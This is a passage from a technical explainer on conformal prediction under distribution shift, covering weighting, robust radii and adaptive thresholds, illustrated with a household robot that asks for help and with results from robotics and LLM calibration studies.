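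Ordinary conformal prediction works because each of the 401 tasks is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift they are no longer equally likely, but the correct probabilities are easy to compute. Suppose we draw one task from calibration and one from deployment, and learn that one is kitchen and the other laundry, but not which is new. The chance that calibration produced the kitchen task and deployment the laundry task is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The laundry task is therefore six times as likely to be the new one, which matches the ratio of the two weights. By the same calculation with 401 tasks, each task's share of the total weight is its probability of being the new one, so the new score is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 0.85. Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability.

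The calculation uses only the probabilities of the inputs, which is valid under covariate shift because the scores then add no information about which task is new. The ratio must also be known, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in the shares.

### The price in effective sample size

Forty laundry scenarios now supply 40% of the weight, so the threshold depends heavily on a few scores. The effective sample size, a common measure of this concentration, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 400²/800 = 200, half the original number of scenarios.

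Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 airfoil noise measurements and simulated a shift by resampling the test data. The target coverage was 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage on the shifted data was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights. Coverage varied more from split to split than without a shift. An unweighted method that used only as many calibration points as the effective sample size had almost the same spread, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

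The formula is only a heuristic, and it is too optimistic for the household robot. With 200 equally weighted scenarios, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. In the laundry example, the standard deviation is about 3.1 points because the heavily weighted tasks also produce most of the misses. An owner who wants 99% confidence that his own calibration set reaches the target coverage must therefore aim for a higher average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that weighted conformal prediction can give this stronger guarantee if it is run at a higher coverage level. By a rough normal approximation, average coverage would have to be 0.91 here, compared with 0.89 before the shift.

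Tasks that are rare in the calibration data cause more trouble. Suppose one of the 400 scenarios was about watering plants, and such requests now make up 20% of the total, so the ratio is 80. When the family asks the robot to water the plants, the new task's own share is 80/480, or about 17%, more than the 15% that may lie above the threshold. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration shares add up to less than the target, as they do here. The robot then offers its whole menu and asks. For kitchen tasks the threshold stays finite, but the plant scenario holds 20% of the weight, so the threshold can't be lower than that scenario's score.

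### Estimating the ratio from the robot's log

The robot's log shows that laundry has gone from 10% to 40% of requests, even though the family will not announce the change. A classifier can learn to tell calibration inputs from recent ones, which need no labels. If it gives an input probability p of being recent, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). With 400 calibration requests and 400 recent ones, which take 40 days to collect, a good classifier gives laundry a probability of 0.8 and kitchen tasks 0.4, so their weights are 4 and 0.67.

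Estimated weights brought average coverage in the airfoil test to 91.0%, whether they came from logistic regression or from random forests, a more flexible classifier. But the airfoil data have only five input variables, and the simulated shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave a probability of 1, which would make the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

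Errors in the weights reduce coverage, though often not by much. After one week the log has only 70 requests, so laundry could easily make up 34% of them when its true share is 40%. Weights based on 34% are exactly right for a home with 34% laundry, and the total variation distance between that home and the real one is 0.06, so coverage is at least 0.79. The actual loss would be about 1.5 points, because coverage on laundry is about 25 points lower than on kitchen tasks. Lei and Candès (2020) prove the general result in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, where coverage is at least the target minus a term for the error in the weights.

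This error can be large with raw text and images. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio directly from text, so they convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and train the classifier on those. They also replace the new task's weight with the largest calibration weight, so that one odd request cannot make the threshold infinite and all tasks share a single threshold. They tested 16 language models on multiple-choice questions after calibrating on a different subject, using KnowNo's score and a target of 90%. For every model, ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of the target on some of the 272 pairs of subjects. Reweighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and helped most where the shortfall was worst, but it made the sets modestly larger.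 It did not bring every pair up to 90%, and its guarantee has an error term that depends on how much the scores differ between subjects.

A classifier can also separate old scenes from new ones so well that the weights stop being useful. After the family's switch from white mugs to blue ones, a classifier that uses colour can identify the old mug scenes perfectly, so they get weights near zero even though they are still useful. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this for cases where a simple variable drives the change. If only the mix of task types has changed, and requests within each type look the same as before, the owner can count tasks instead of using a classifier, and weight each old scene by how common its task type is now relative to before.

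Large estimated ratios are the least reliable, because they come from inputs that are rare in the calibration data. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) therefore caps the weights at a limit B while estimating them, and raises the target coverage to compensate. Apart from a margin for estimation error, the increase is one minus the average capped weight. A cap of 3 is a poor choice for the household robot, because it lowers the average weight to 0.9, which raises the target from 0.85 to 0.95, and it increases the effective sample size only from 200 to about 249. Capping makes more sense if the large ratios belong to a small part of the deployment tasks. If 2% of tasks have a ratio of 80 and no other ratio exceeds 10, a cap of 10 adds less than two percentage points to the target.

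Wang and Goel tested this on wildlife photographs from camera locations that the classifier had not seen, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell significantly short. Weighted prediction averaged about 80% with or without the cap, but the capped version varied less between trials. Setting the cap B to 40 or 80 led to significant undercoverage.

Before using any weights, the owner can check whether they make the calibration data resemble the recent log. The weighted calibration requests should have about the same share of laundry requests, long instructions and requests from each family member as the log. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops a test for this that remains valid however often the owner looks at the result.

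### Weights that favour recent tasks

Sometimes nobody knows what has changed, but last week resembles today more than last winter does. For this case, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses weights fixed in advance. The new task has weight 1, the latest labelled task has weight ρ, the one before it has weight ρ², and so on, for some ρ slightly below 1. The threshold is again the weighted quantile.

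These weights don't restore exact coverage after a shift, but they limit the loss. If the tasks are independent,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 × the sum of p_i × TV(task i, new task),

where p_i is the share of task i. The factor of two is there because the proof swaps an old task with the new one, which changes the list in two places. If the distribution moves by at most d per task, the bound becomes 2d/(1 − ρ). If it changed suddenly k tasks ago and has been stable since, the bound is ρᵏ, however drastic the change was.

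Suppose the laundry share rises steadily from 10% to 40% over 90 days. At ten tasks a day, the distribution moves by 0.3/900, or 1/3,000, with each task. The table assumes that every task gets a label and that the robot already has many past labels.

| ρ | Weight halves after | Effective sample size | Spread of coverage (standard deviation) | Loss under the laundry drift, at most | Loss 30 days after a sudden change, at most |
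|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.4 days | 39 | 5.7 points | 1.3 points | 0 points |
| 0.99 | 7 days | 199 | 2.5 points | 6.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.995 | 14 days | 399 | 1.8 points | 13 points | 22 points |
| 0.999 | 69 days | 1,999 | 0.8 points | 67 points | 74 points |

A value of 0.99 seems reasonable for this robot. The bound of 6.7 points is pessimistic, since the laundry share in the weighted history lags the current share by only about three percentage points, which lowers coverage by about one point. But one week after a sudden change the bound is still 49 points, so the method offers little protection in the days when the owner needs it most.

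The bigger difficulty is that ρ shrinks the weights with each labelled task rather than each day. If the robot gets only one label a day, a ρ of 0.99 halves the weight after 69 days instead of 7, and the bound for the laundry drift grows tenfold to 67 points. Recency weights also don't help a robot whose labels all date from before its deployment, because it has no recent labels to favour.

In experiments with ρ = 0.99 and a target coverage of 90%, the method recovered most of the lost coverage. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%, and the prediction intervals became about 7% wider. In a simulation with two sudden changes, coverage rose from 83.5% to 88.4%. If nothing has changed, fixed weights keep the full coverage guarantee, but estimated density ratios may not.

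Fixed weights can also favour data from places similar to the one being predicted. In a test on the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers used results from counties in the Eastern time zone to predict results in the rest of the country. Weights based on demographic similarity raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0%, still well below the 90% target. A manufacturer could likewise weight calibration homes by their similarity to a customer's home, but would probably also get only a partial correction.

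### Calibrating by what the camera sees

An owner may not know how much laundry there will be next month. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) guarantees coverage under every shift in a family chosen in advance, rather than under a single known shift. If the family includes every mixture of kitchen and laundry tasks, the robot has to meet the coverage target on each kind of task separately, so the owner doesn't need to know the mixture.

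OCULAR (*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson, 2026) learns such groups from camera images. It calibrates predictions of where a robot will be after its next movement. The robot's motion model assumes normal grip, but some of the floor is slippery. OCULAR turns each image into a map of the ground ahead and compresses the map into a few numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and the planned action to sort the calibration data into groups with similar scores. OCULAR then sets a separate threshold for each group, using data that the tree was not trained on. In effect, calibration scenarios in the same group as the new case have weight 1 and all others have weight 0.

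The tests took place in simulation, on four flat maps and three snowy roads that were more realistic. OCULAR used calibration data only from the other maps of the same kind, while the single threshold used data from the test map itself. The target was 90%.

| Coverage | Flat maps, normal floor | Flat maps, slippery floor | Roads, normal surface | Roads, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCULAR | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% | 90.4–91.5% | 90.1–91.0% |
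| Single threshold | 100% | 61.8–71.6% | 99.1–99.8% | 85.9–93.0% |
| OCULAR without images | 100% | 88.9–90.7% | 96.0–97.4% | 75.6–82.1% |

Without images, the tree cannot separate ice from normal ground, and coverage on ice falls to between 75.6% and 82.1%. On one of the three roads, this version completed none of its 30 drives without a collision. The full method completed all its drives safely on every map, although its guarantee applies to a single step, not a whole drive.

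The slippery regions that Marques and Berenson call "out-of-distribution" are so only for the motion model, because the calibration data contained plenty of slippery floor from other maps. The results therefore show that a robot can recognise a known condition in a new place, but not that it can cope with an unknown one. Recognising known conditions would still be useful to a manufacturer who calibrates in many homes. The method needed at least 176,000 recorded movements, and some settings of the tree and the image compression led to undercoverage. The tree required at least 300 examples in every group, and a household robot would need a month to collect that many tasks for a single group.

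### When no weight can help

Suppose the family buys an iron, and ironing soon makes up 10% of the tasks. The calibration set contains no ironing, so the ratio would divide by zero. If the robot meets its target of 85% on everything else and misses on all the ironing, overall coverage is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. To compensate, it would need 94.4% coverage on the other tasks, and would ask many needless questions about them. It would ask fewer questions if it asked about every ironing task, which adds one question a day. The weighted threshold does this automatically if the classifier recognises ironing as new and gives it a huge weight. The method of Lin and colleagues does not, because it caps that weight and applies the common threshold to ironing too.

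A changed preference is worse, because reweighting can then do harm. In the old scenarios from the family that now wants its mugs washed by hand, the dishwasher has a score of 0.10. If the family also asks for clean mugs more often than before, the density ratio gives those low scores more weight, which tends to lower the threshold even though the true scores have risen sharply. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) bounds the failure rate with separate terms for errors in the weights and for changes in the right answers. A longer log of requests can shrink the first term but not the second. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) includes a test of the assumption that only the inputs have changed, but any such test needs some labelled tasks from the deployment.

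Recency weights respond to a new preference once labels for it arrive. With ρ = 0.99, tasks from after the change hold about 95% of the weight 30 days later. But mugs are 5% of the robot's tasks, and the target allows misses on 15% of tasks, so the robot can meet its target and still put the handmade mugs in the dishwasher every time.

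## Widen the prediction sets to cover a bounded shift

Reweighting works only if the owner can measure which tasks have become more common, and it cannot correct for a changed preference. Robust conformal prediction needs only a limit on the size of the change. The owner chooses how to measure the distance between two distributions, then picks a radius, the largest distance he wants protection against. He sets the threshold high enough to reach the target coverage under every distribution within that radius of the calibration distribution. The inputs, the right answers and the scoring may all change, as long as the total change stays within the radius. However, the prediction sets are larger, so the robot asks more questions even when nothing has changed.

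### A limit on the share of tasks that change

The simplest version uses the total variation distance. Since coverage can fall by at most this distance, a robot that has to keep 1 − ε after any shift of size r can calibrate at

1 − ε + r.

To keep coverage at 0.85 under a shift of radius 0.05, the household robot calibrates at 0.90. With 400 scenarios, 401 × 0.90 = 360.9, so the threshold moves from the 341st to the 361st smallest score. A lower level would not be enough for every shift of this size, because the worst shift could replace 5% of the tasks, all of which the robot used to cover, with tasks that score above the threshold.

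The family that now wants its mugs washed by hand comes close to this worst case. Mug requests make up 5% of the robot's tasks, and the robot used to cover all of them but now misses them all. Coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.85, which still meets the target, but only because the wider sets prevent enough mistakes on other tasks to offset the mistakes on mugs.

| Radius | Calibration level | Threshold, out of 400 scores | Threshold with the 99% guarantee | Misses in ten tasks if nothing changes |
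|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 341st | 357th | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 361st | 374th | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 381st | 390th | 0.5 |
| 0.14 | 0.99 | 397th | infinite | 0.1 |
| 0.15 or more | 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

(The last column refers to the ordinary threshold in the third.)

At a radius of 0.15, a shift could replace 15% of the tasks with ones the robot always misses, which alone would reach the target failure rate. The robot then can't miss any other task, so every prediction set has to include all five options and the robot always asks for help. Larger radii also require more calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest calibration set that gives a finite threshold. For a 15% target failure rate, that is 9 scenarios at a radius of 0.05 and 99 at 0.14. The 99% guarantee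 for the calibration set actually drawn would need 459 scenarios at 0.14, so 400 are too few.

The shift in the laundry example had a distance of 0.3, so this method would make the robot ask about everything, even though coverage fell only from 0.883 to 0.772. The owner can make the robot less cautious by measuring the distance between score distributions instead of task distributions. If the score distributions for kitchen and laundry tasks are 0.4 apart, the shift moves the overall score distribution by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The robot can then calibrate at 0.97, which is still very cautious.

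### A limit on how much the proportions change

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a family of distances based on w, the ratio of deployment to calibration probability that served as a weight in the last section. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution, for some function f. The chi-squared divergence, for example, uses f(w) = (w − 1)². It is small if all tasks have become slightly more or less common, and large if a few have become much more common.

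For any radius, the worst-case threshold is again an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, at a higher level. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this level depends only on the divergence, the radius and the target, so a computer can find it with a simple search, whatever the scores look like. For the chi-squared divergence there is a formula. If coverage at calibration is β and the radius is ρ, then

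coverage after the shift ≥ β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

This is because the change in coverage equals the covariance between a task's weight and whether the robot covers it. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which are at most √ρ for the weight and exactly √(β(1 − β)) for coverage.

In the laundry example, kitchen tasks have weight 0.67 and laundry tasks have weight 4, so the divergence is 0.9 × 0.33² + 0.1 × 3² = 1. To guarantee 0.85 coverage at this radius, the robot must calibrate at 0.982, which makes the threshold the 394th smallest score. The weighted method needed a threshold with coverage of only 0.925 on the calibration mixture. The level is higher here because the guarantee must hold without information about which tasks will become more common. The threshold is still finite, unlike the one for a total variation radius of 0.3, because the chi-squared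 radius rules out shifts that concentrate on a few of the worst tasks.

This distance suits a home where familiar tasks change in frequency, but not one where new kinds of task appear. If the calibration data contain no ironing, the ratio for ironing is infinite, and so is the divergence. Measuring the divergence between scores instead can avoid this problem, because some kitchen tasks may have had the same scores as the ironing. A total variation radius of 0.10 covers the ironing whatever its scores, as long as it makes up no more than 10% of the tasks.

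### Many small changes and a few large ones

A new language model or a new lamp can change every score slightly. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe such changes with two radii. Every score may move by up to m, and a share r of the cases may change in any way at all. The worst-case threshold is then

(the quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − ε + r) + m.

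This is the total variation rule when m = 0. If r = 0, every case can change by at most m. As before, the threshold becomes infinite when r reaches 0.15.

The model update raised the metal bowl's score from 0.65 to 0.70, just above the threshold of 0.68. With m = 0.05, the threshold would have been 0.73, so the set would have included both bowls and the robot would have asked. If the owner also wanted to allow for 5% of tasks being entirely new, he would add 0.05 to the 361st smallest score instead of the 341st.

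Aolaritei and colleagues can also start from a limit on how much the inputs change, such as how much each pixel of an image may vary. The score must then change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Instructions in ordinary language fit this condition poorly, because a single word such as "not" can reverse the right answer. For a language-model planner, setting both radii directly on the scores makes more sense.

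### Where the radius comes from

These guarantees hold only if the real shift is within the radius, and the calibration data cannot show how much future data will differ. Cauchois and colleagues call the right level of robustness perhaps the most glaring open question in their work.

An owner can measure past shifts to help choose the radius. Zhao and colleagues estimated the total variation distance in their robot test by comparing the scores of 800 runs from each of the two distributions. They did this to check their theory, and say that in practice the radius can be a tuning parameter. An owner with hundreds of labelled recent tasks could recalibrate instead of setting a radius for a shift that has already happened. A measured shift is more useful for planning for the next one. For example, he might use last year's change from winter to spring to decide how much shift to allow for this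 year.

Such estimates need a lot of data, because chance differences between two samples look like a shift. Suppose the owner sorts the scores into ten equally common ranges and compares the shares of old and recent scores that fall into each. Even with no shift, the estimated distance averages about 0.08 when each sample has 400 scores. If the recent sample has only 70 scores, from one week of tasks, the average rises to about 0.155, which is enough to make the robot ask every time.

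A manufacturer can instead calibrate on one group of homes and measure how far the scores in each of 20 other homes are from the calibration scores. If homes are exchangeable, a new customer's home is further away than all 20 with probability 1/21, or about 5%, so the largest of the 20 distances is a reasonable radius. But measuring the distances well requires hundreds of labelled tasks from each home, and the distances only reflect differences between homes, not changes within one home over a year.

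Cauchois and colleagues search a single calibration set for large groups of similar inputs with especially low coverage, and raise the threshold until most such groups reach the target. A quicker version uses half of the data to find the direction in which the scores rise fastest and the other half to set the threshold. In the household robot's data, the search might find laundry, which makes up 10% of the tasks and has coverage of 0.55. If the owner raises the threshold until laundry reaches 0.85, laundry can grow to any share of the tasks without coverage falling below the target. The search cannot find ironing, though, because the calibration set has none.

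They tested this on image classifiers, using new test images that other researchers had collected by following the datasets' original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust thresholds gave higher coverage with every way of estimating the radius, and the prediction sets were not much larger. This result is encouraging because the shift wasn't designed to fit the method. But the new images showed the same kinds of object as the old ones, and a household may change more than that.

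The remaining option is to set the radius by judgement, which is easier with some distances than others. An owner can say that at most one task in twenty will be of a new kind, which is a total variation radius of 0.05. Hardly anyone could say whether next year's chi-squared divergence will be 0.1 or 1. In the worst case, total variation distances add up from month to month, so if the tasks change by at most 0.02 a month, a radius of 0.05 covers the shift for two and a half months. After seven and a half months the possible shift reaches 0.15, and no finite threshold can guarantee the target.

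### When the radius is too small

If the shift exceeds the radius, the coverage guarantee declines gradually. With total variation, it falls below the target by exactly the excess. For example, a robot calibrated for 0.90 coverage under shifts of up to 0.05 still has coverage of at least 0.90 − (0.12 − 0.05) = 0.83 under a shift of 0.12.

Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for f-divergences. Suppose the owner expects laundry to grow from 10% to 20% of tasks, a chi-squared divergence of 0.11, and therefore calibrates at 0.933. If laundry reaches 40% instead, the guarantee falls to 0.68. Actual coverage would be slightly above 0.85, because a level of 0.925 was already enough for this shift.

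The same thing happened in their tests on nine regression datasets with artificial shifts, where they fixed the chi-squared radius at 0.01. On five of the datasets, average coverage stayed above the target even though the real divergences were between 0.02 and 3.65. A radius that is too small often works because real shifts are rarely the worst ones possible, but the owner can then only call it a safety margin that has held up in tests, not a guarantee.

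### A safety monitor for a robot arm

Three studies have applied these methods to robots, all to predict where an arm, a vehicle or a pedestrian will go. None of the robots chooses from a menu of actions or asks a person for help.

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that predicts during a run whether a system will satisfy a formal specification, such as "the aircraft stays at least 60 feet high". Their direct method puts a single conformal bound on how well the system will satisfy the whole specification. Their indirect methods bound each condition at each moment, so an engineer can see what is about to go wrong, but this makes the monitor more conservative.

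The first test used a simulated F-16 whose height had random noise, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in the test. The target was 0.80 and the total variation radius was 0.142, so the robust calibration used a level of 0.942, with 2,000 runs. Over 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, the direct method reached the target only in its robust version. The indirect methods reached it with or without the correction for the shift, because they were already conservative enough.

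In the second test, a simulated Franka robot arm moved a small box to its goal and had to keep below a speed limit while near a human inspector. The shift moved the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each direction. The total variation distance between the starting positions before and after the shift was about 0.10, but the researchers estimated a distance of only 0.051 for the scores of the direct method. They used 0.076 for the indirect methods. They calibrated on 1,500 runs, tested on 200 and repeated this 50 times. The robust indirect methods stayed above the target of 0.80. This is little evidence of how a robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the shift was tiny and the researchers left out all runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box.

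A help-seeking robot's average coverage can also exceed its target. Under the 99% guarantee, the household robot's average coverage is 0.89, so a shift of 0.04 would leave the average at the target even with a radius of zero. But absorbing the shift this way uses up the margin that protected the owner against an unlucky calibration set.

The robust threshold carries over to KnowNo, which already gives each task a single score, so only the calibration level has to change. With five options, however, the effect of a wider set increases in steps, because the robot can only act or ask, whereas a motion planner can keep a few more centimetres away from a person. At a threshold of 0.95, an option needs a probability of only 0.05 to enter the set. The robot then acts alone only if all four other options are below 0.05, which requires the most likely option to have a probability above 0.80.

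The owner must also set the radius for whole tasks. If 3% of steps change arbitrarily, up to 15% of five-step tasks contain a changed step, and the robot has to ask about everything. But if no step's score rises by more than 0.05, the task's highest score doesn't either, so m stays at 0.05 however long the task is.

### Generated calibration data with a robust margin

A single radius that covers every condition a robot might meet would be very large. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) reduce the radius by observing the current conditions. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, accounts for most of the change in how other road users behave. A diffusion model (a generative model that turns random noise into realistic data) learns how the nonconformity scores depend on this quantity. During a drive, the vehicle measures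 the quantity, generates calibration scores for the measured value and computes a threshold from them. The robust margin then only has to cover the difference between generated and real scores.

This still requires finding a radius. Rahaman and colleagues suggest three sources for it: a few runs under the new conditions, a mathematical bound based on the diffusion model's error, or pooled data from the most similar conditions already seen.

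The simulation had a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles' goals moved further and further sideways. The diffusion model was trained on only five of these environments. The observed quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The target probability was 0.90.

| Calibration | Result when the vehicle planned once and did not replan |
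|---|---|
| Fixed data from one setting | Frequent safety violations |
| Generated data, no margin | Some safety violations |
| Generated data, margin estimated from test runs | Nearly perfect safety, coverage at the target in all ten environments |
| Generated data, margin from the mathematical bound | Nearly perfect safety, coverage at the target in all ten environments |

Both parts were necessary, since generated data without a margin did not keep the vehicle safe. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate does not prove that the prediction regions are valid. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and planning with 500 to 1,000 generated samples took less than half a second. The bound limits the root-mean-square difference between generated and real scores, but the margin used in the experiment assumes a limit on the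 difference for every score.

For a help-seeking robot, the observed quantity could be the number of objects in view, the number of people at home or the expected number of steps. Generation would be easier than in traffic, because the generator only has to produce one number between 0 and 1 for each task, the score of the correct action. But it needs labelled tasks from several levels of clutter for training, and separate labelled tasks for validation. Suppose it produces a threshold of 0.74 for a counter with twelve objects, and its scores are off by at most 0.04. The robot then uses a threshold of 0.78, so the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.22. On an almost empty counter, the threshold might be only 0.60, and the robot would ask for help much less often.

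For tasks with several steps, the generator should produce one score for the whole task. Generating scores separately for each step would lose the dependence between steps, which determines how often the worst step's score exceeds the threshold. The method also responds only to changes that affect the observed quantity. When the family starts washing its mugs by hand, the number of objects on the counter stays the same, so the margin would have to cover the whole change.

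### When the robot's own policy changes people's behaviour

A new threshold changes how often the robot asks for help, which can change what people ask it to do. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with the same kind of feedback loop between a car and a pedestrian. The car keeps a safety distance based on how far the pedestrian might stray from a predicted path. If the car changes its driving, the pedestrian walks differently, and the old distance may no longer be right.

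Their method works in episodes. The car drives many times with the same policy and calibrates on the pedestrian's actual paths, which gives a radius q around the prediction. This radius is valid for the current policy but not for the next one. The researchers therefore assume that the pedestrian's path changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the car's controls, and that the controls change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in radius. The product of the two multiples is a sensitivity κ. The next radius must then satisfy

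next radius ≥ q + κ × |next radius − current radius|.

If q is smaller than the current radius, the smallest solution is (q + κ × current radius)/(1 + κ). Suppose the car's current radius is 2 metres, 1 metre would have been enough in the new data, and κ is 0.25. The next radius is (1 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.2 metres. The extra 0.2 metres cover how the pedestrian might react to the car driving closer.

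If the first radius is safe and the sensitivities are correct, the guarantee holds in each episode with high probability, whereas online methods generally guarantee only an average over time. The radius also stabilizes if κ is below 1/3 and the calibration errors shrink.

In the simulated car study, target coverage was 0.90 and each episode had 1,000 runs. The prediction ignored the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The robust radius started cautiously large and shrank to about 0.78, while coverage stayed at the target. With recalibration after every episode but no correction, coverage of the pedestrian's path fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius had stabilised. Coverage also ended near zero when the radius was calibrated only once.

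A second study, with one quadcopter flying among five others and 200 runs per episode, was less informative because the simpler rules were also safe in every run. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the policy changes. The robust radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 and settled, although the proof that it settles did not apply at the sensitivity used, 0.6.

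A help-seeking robot can start safely by asking about every task, which would also give it 400 labelled tasks in the first 40 days. The sensitivity is harder to replace, because no law of motion limits how people respond to questions. One could instead assume that lowering the threshold by 0.1 shifts the task distribution by at most 0.05 in total variation.

Suppose the threshold is 1, so the robot asks about everything, and 96% of the correct actions score below 0.85 and 90% score below 0.74. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would change at most 7.5% of the tasks, so coverage would be at least 0.96 − 0.075 = 0.885. Lowering it to 0.74 could change up to 13% of the tasks, so the guaranteed coverage would be only 0.77. The robot should therefore lower the threshold to 0.85 first, collect another 400 labelled tasks and then lower it again.

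Nobody has measured whether 5% is realistic. A manufacturer could try different thresholds in similar homes and compare the number of requests, but it would need many homes to tell a real difference from chance. Each round also takes at least 40 days, or longer if the robot doesn't get a label for every task. A family's habits can change for other reasons in that time. If the owner allows another 3% for such changes, the guarantee at a threshold of 0.85 falls from 0.885 to 0.855, which leaves almost no room for a further shift.

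## Adjust the threshold after each observed outcome

Online conformal prediction does not require a radius, but it does require the outcome of each task. It raises the threshold when the prediction set misses the right action, which makes the next sets larger, and lowers it slightly when the set contains the right action. We assume for now that the robot always learns which of the two happened.

### Adaptive conformal inference

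Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the first of these methods. It keeps the calibration scores and changes the failure rate at which the robot reads its threshold from them. Write α_t for the working rate on task t (papers on online methods usually write α for the target ε) and err_t for the outcome, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. After each task,

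α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(ε − err_t),

where the step size γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0085 and a hit raises it by 0.0015. Five misses in a row lower it from 0.15 to 0.1075, which moves the threshold from the 341st to the 358th smallest of the 400 scores. If the robot misses on 3 tasks in 20, the 3 falls and the 17 rises cancel exactly.

The proof that the average miss rate approaches the target has two steps. The first is to show that the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the rate drops below 0, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option, so the robot can't miss and the rate goes up. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so the robot must miss and the rate goes down. Each update changes the rate by at most γ, so it can't go more than γ below 0 or above 1.

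Second, add up the updates over T tasks. The intermediate rates cancel, which leaves

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ × (εT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT gives

average miss rate − ε = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The difference is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT) in size, so it shrinks to zero as T grows.

The proof doesn't use probability or assume exchangeability. It holds for every sequence of tasks, even if preferences change, the language model is replaced, or a family changes its requests because of the robot's questions.

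For the household robot, with a step of 0.01 and 1,000 tasks (100 days), the bound is 0.86/10 = 0.086. Most of this margin allows for a miss rate below the target, which is harmless. The miss rate exceeds the target only if the working rate ends lower than it started, and the working rate can only fall from 0.15 to −0.01. The excess is therefore at most 0.16/10 = 0.016, or 166 misses instead of 150. The miss rate can fall below the target by at most 0.086, so the robot will miss at least 64 times in 1,000 tasks. This holds however good the language model is, because a long run of hits lowers the threshold until the robot misses.

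### Choosing the step size

A larger step tightens the bound and speeds up the response to a change, but it also makes the threshold fluctuate more. Suppose the home changes so that the robot needs a working rate of 0.05 to keep its misses at 15%. At the old rate of 0.15, it now misses on 24% of tasks. Gibbs and Candès derive the average path of the updates in a simple model where two straight lines relate the miss rate to the working rate. The table applies their formula to this change. The last column roughly estimates what the standard deviation of coverage would be if nothing had changed.

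| Step size | Average error after 1,000 tasks, at most | Misses in a row until the set holds everything | Time until the excess halves | Extra misses in total | Spread of coverage without a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.171 | 36 | 15 days | 20 | 1.8 points |
| 0.01 | 0.086 | 18 | 8 days | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 0.018 | 4 | 1.5 days | 2 | 5.7 points |

Recovery from a bad run is slow because each hit raises the working rate only slightly. With a step of 0.01, 18 misses in a row make the robot ask about everything. The robot then needs about 100 hits, or ten days, to bring the working rate back to 0.15, and for most of that time it asks more than necessary.

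The best step depends on how fast the home changes. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is smallest when the step is proportional to the square root of the change in the ideal working rate from one task to the next. An owner doesn't know how large that change is. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the volatility of 12 stocks with a target of 90% coverage. With a fixed rate, the prediction sets failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. However, a family would notice two weeks of poor coverage even if the two-year average were on target.

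### Moving the threshold directly

The working rate is an indirect control. Near zero, one more miss can move the threshold from the highest calibration score to infinity. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, avoid this jump by applying the same update to the threshold q itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − ε).

This method is called quantile tracking. The same cancellation proves that the average approaches the target as long as the scores are bounded. If the scores are between 0 and 1 and the step size is η, the average after T tasks differs from the target by at most (1 + η)/(ηT). For a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 tasks, that is 0.021.

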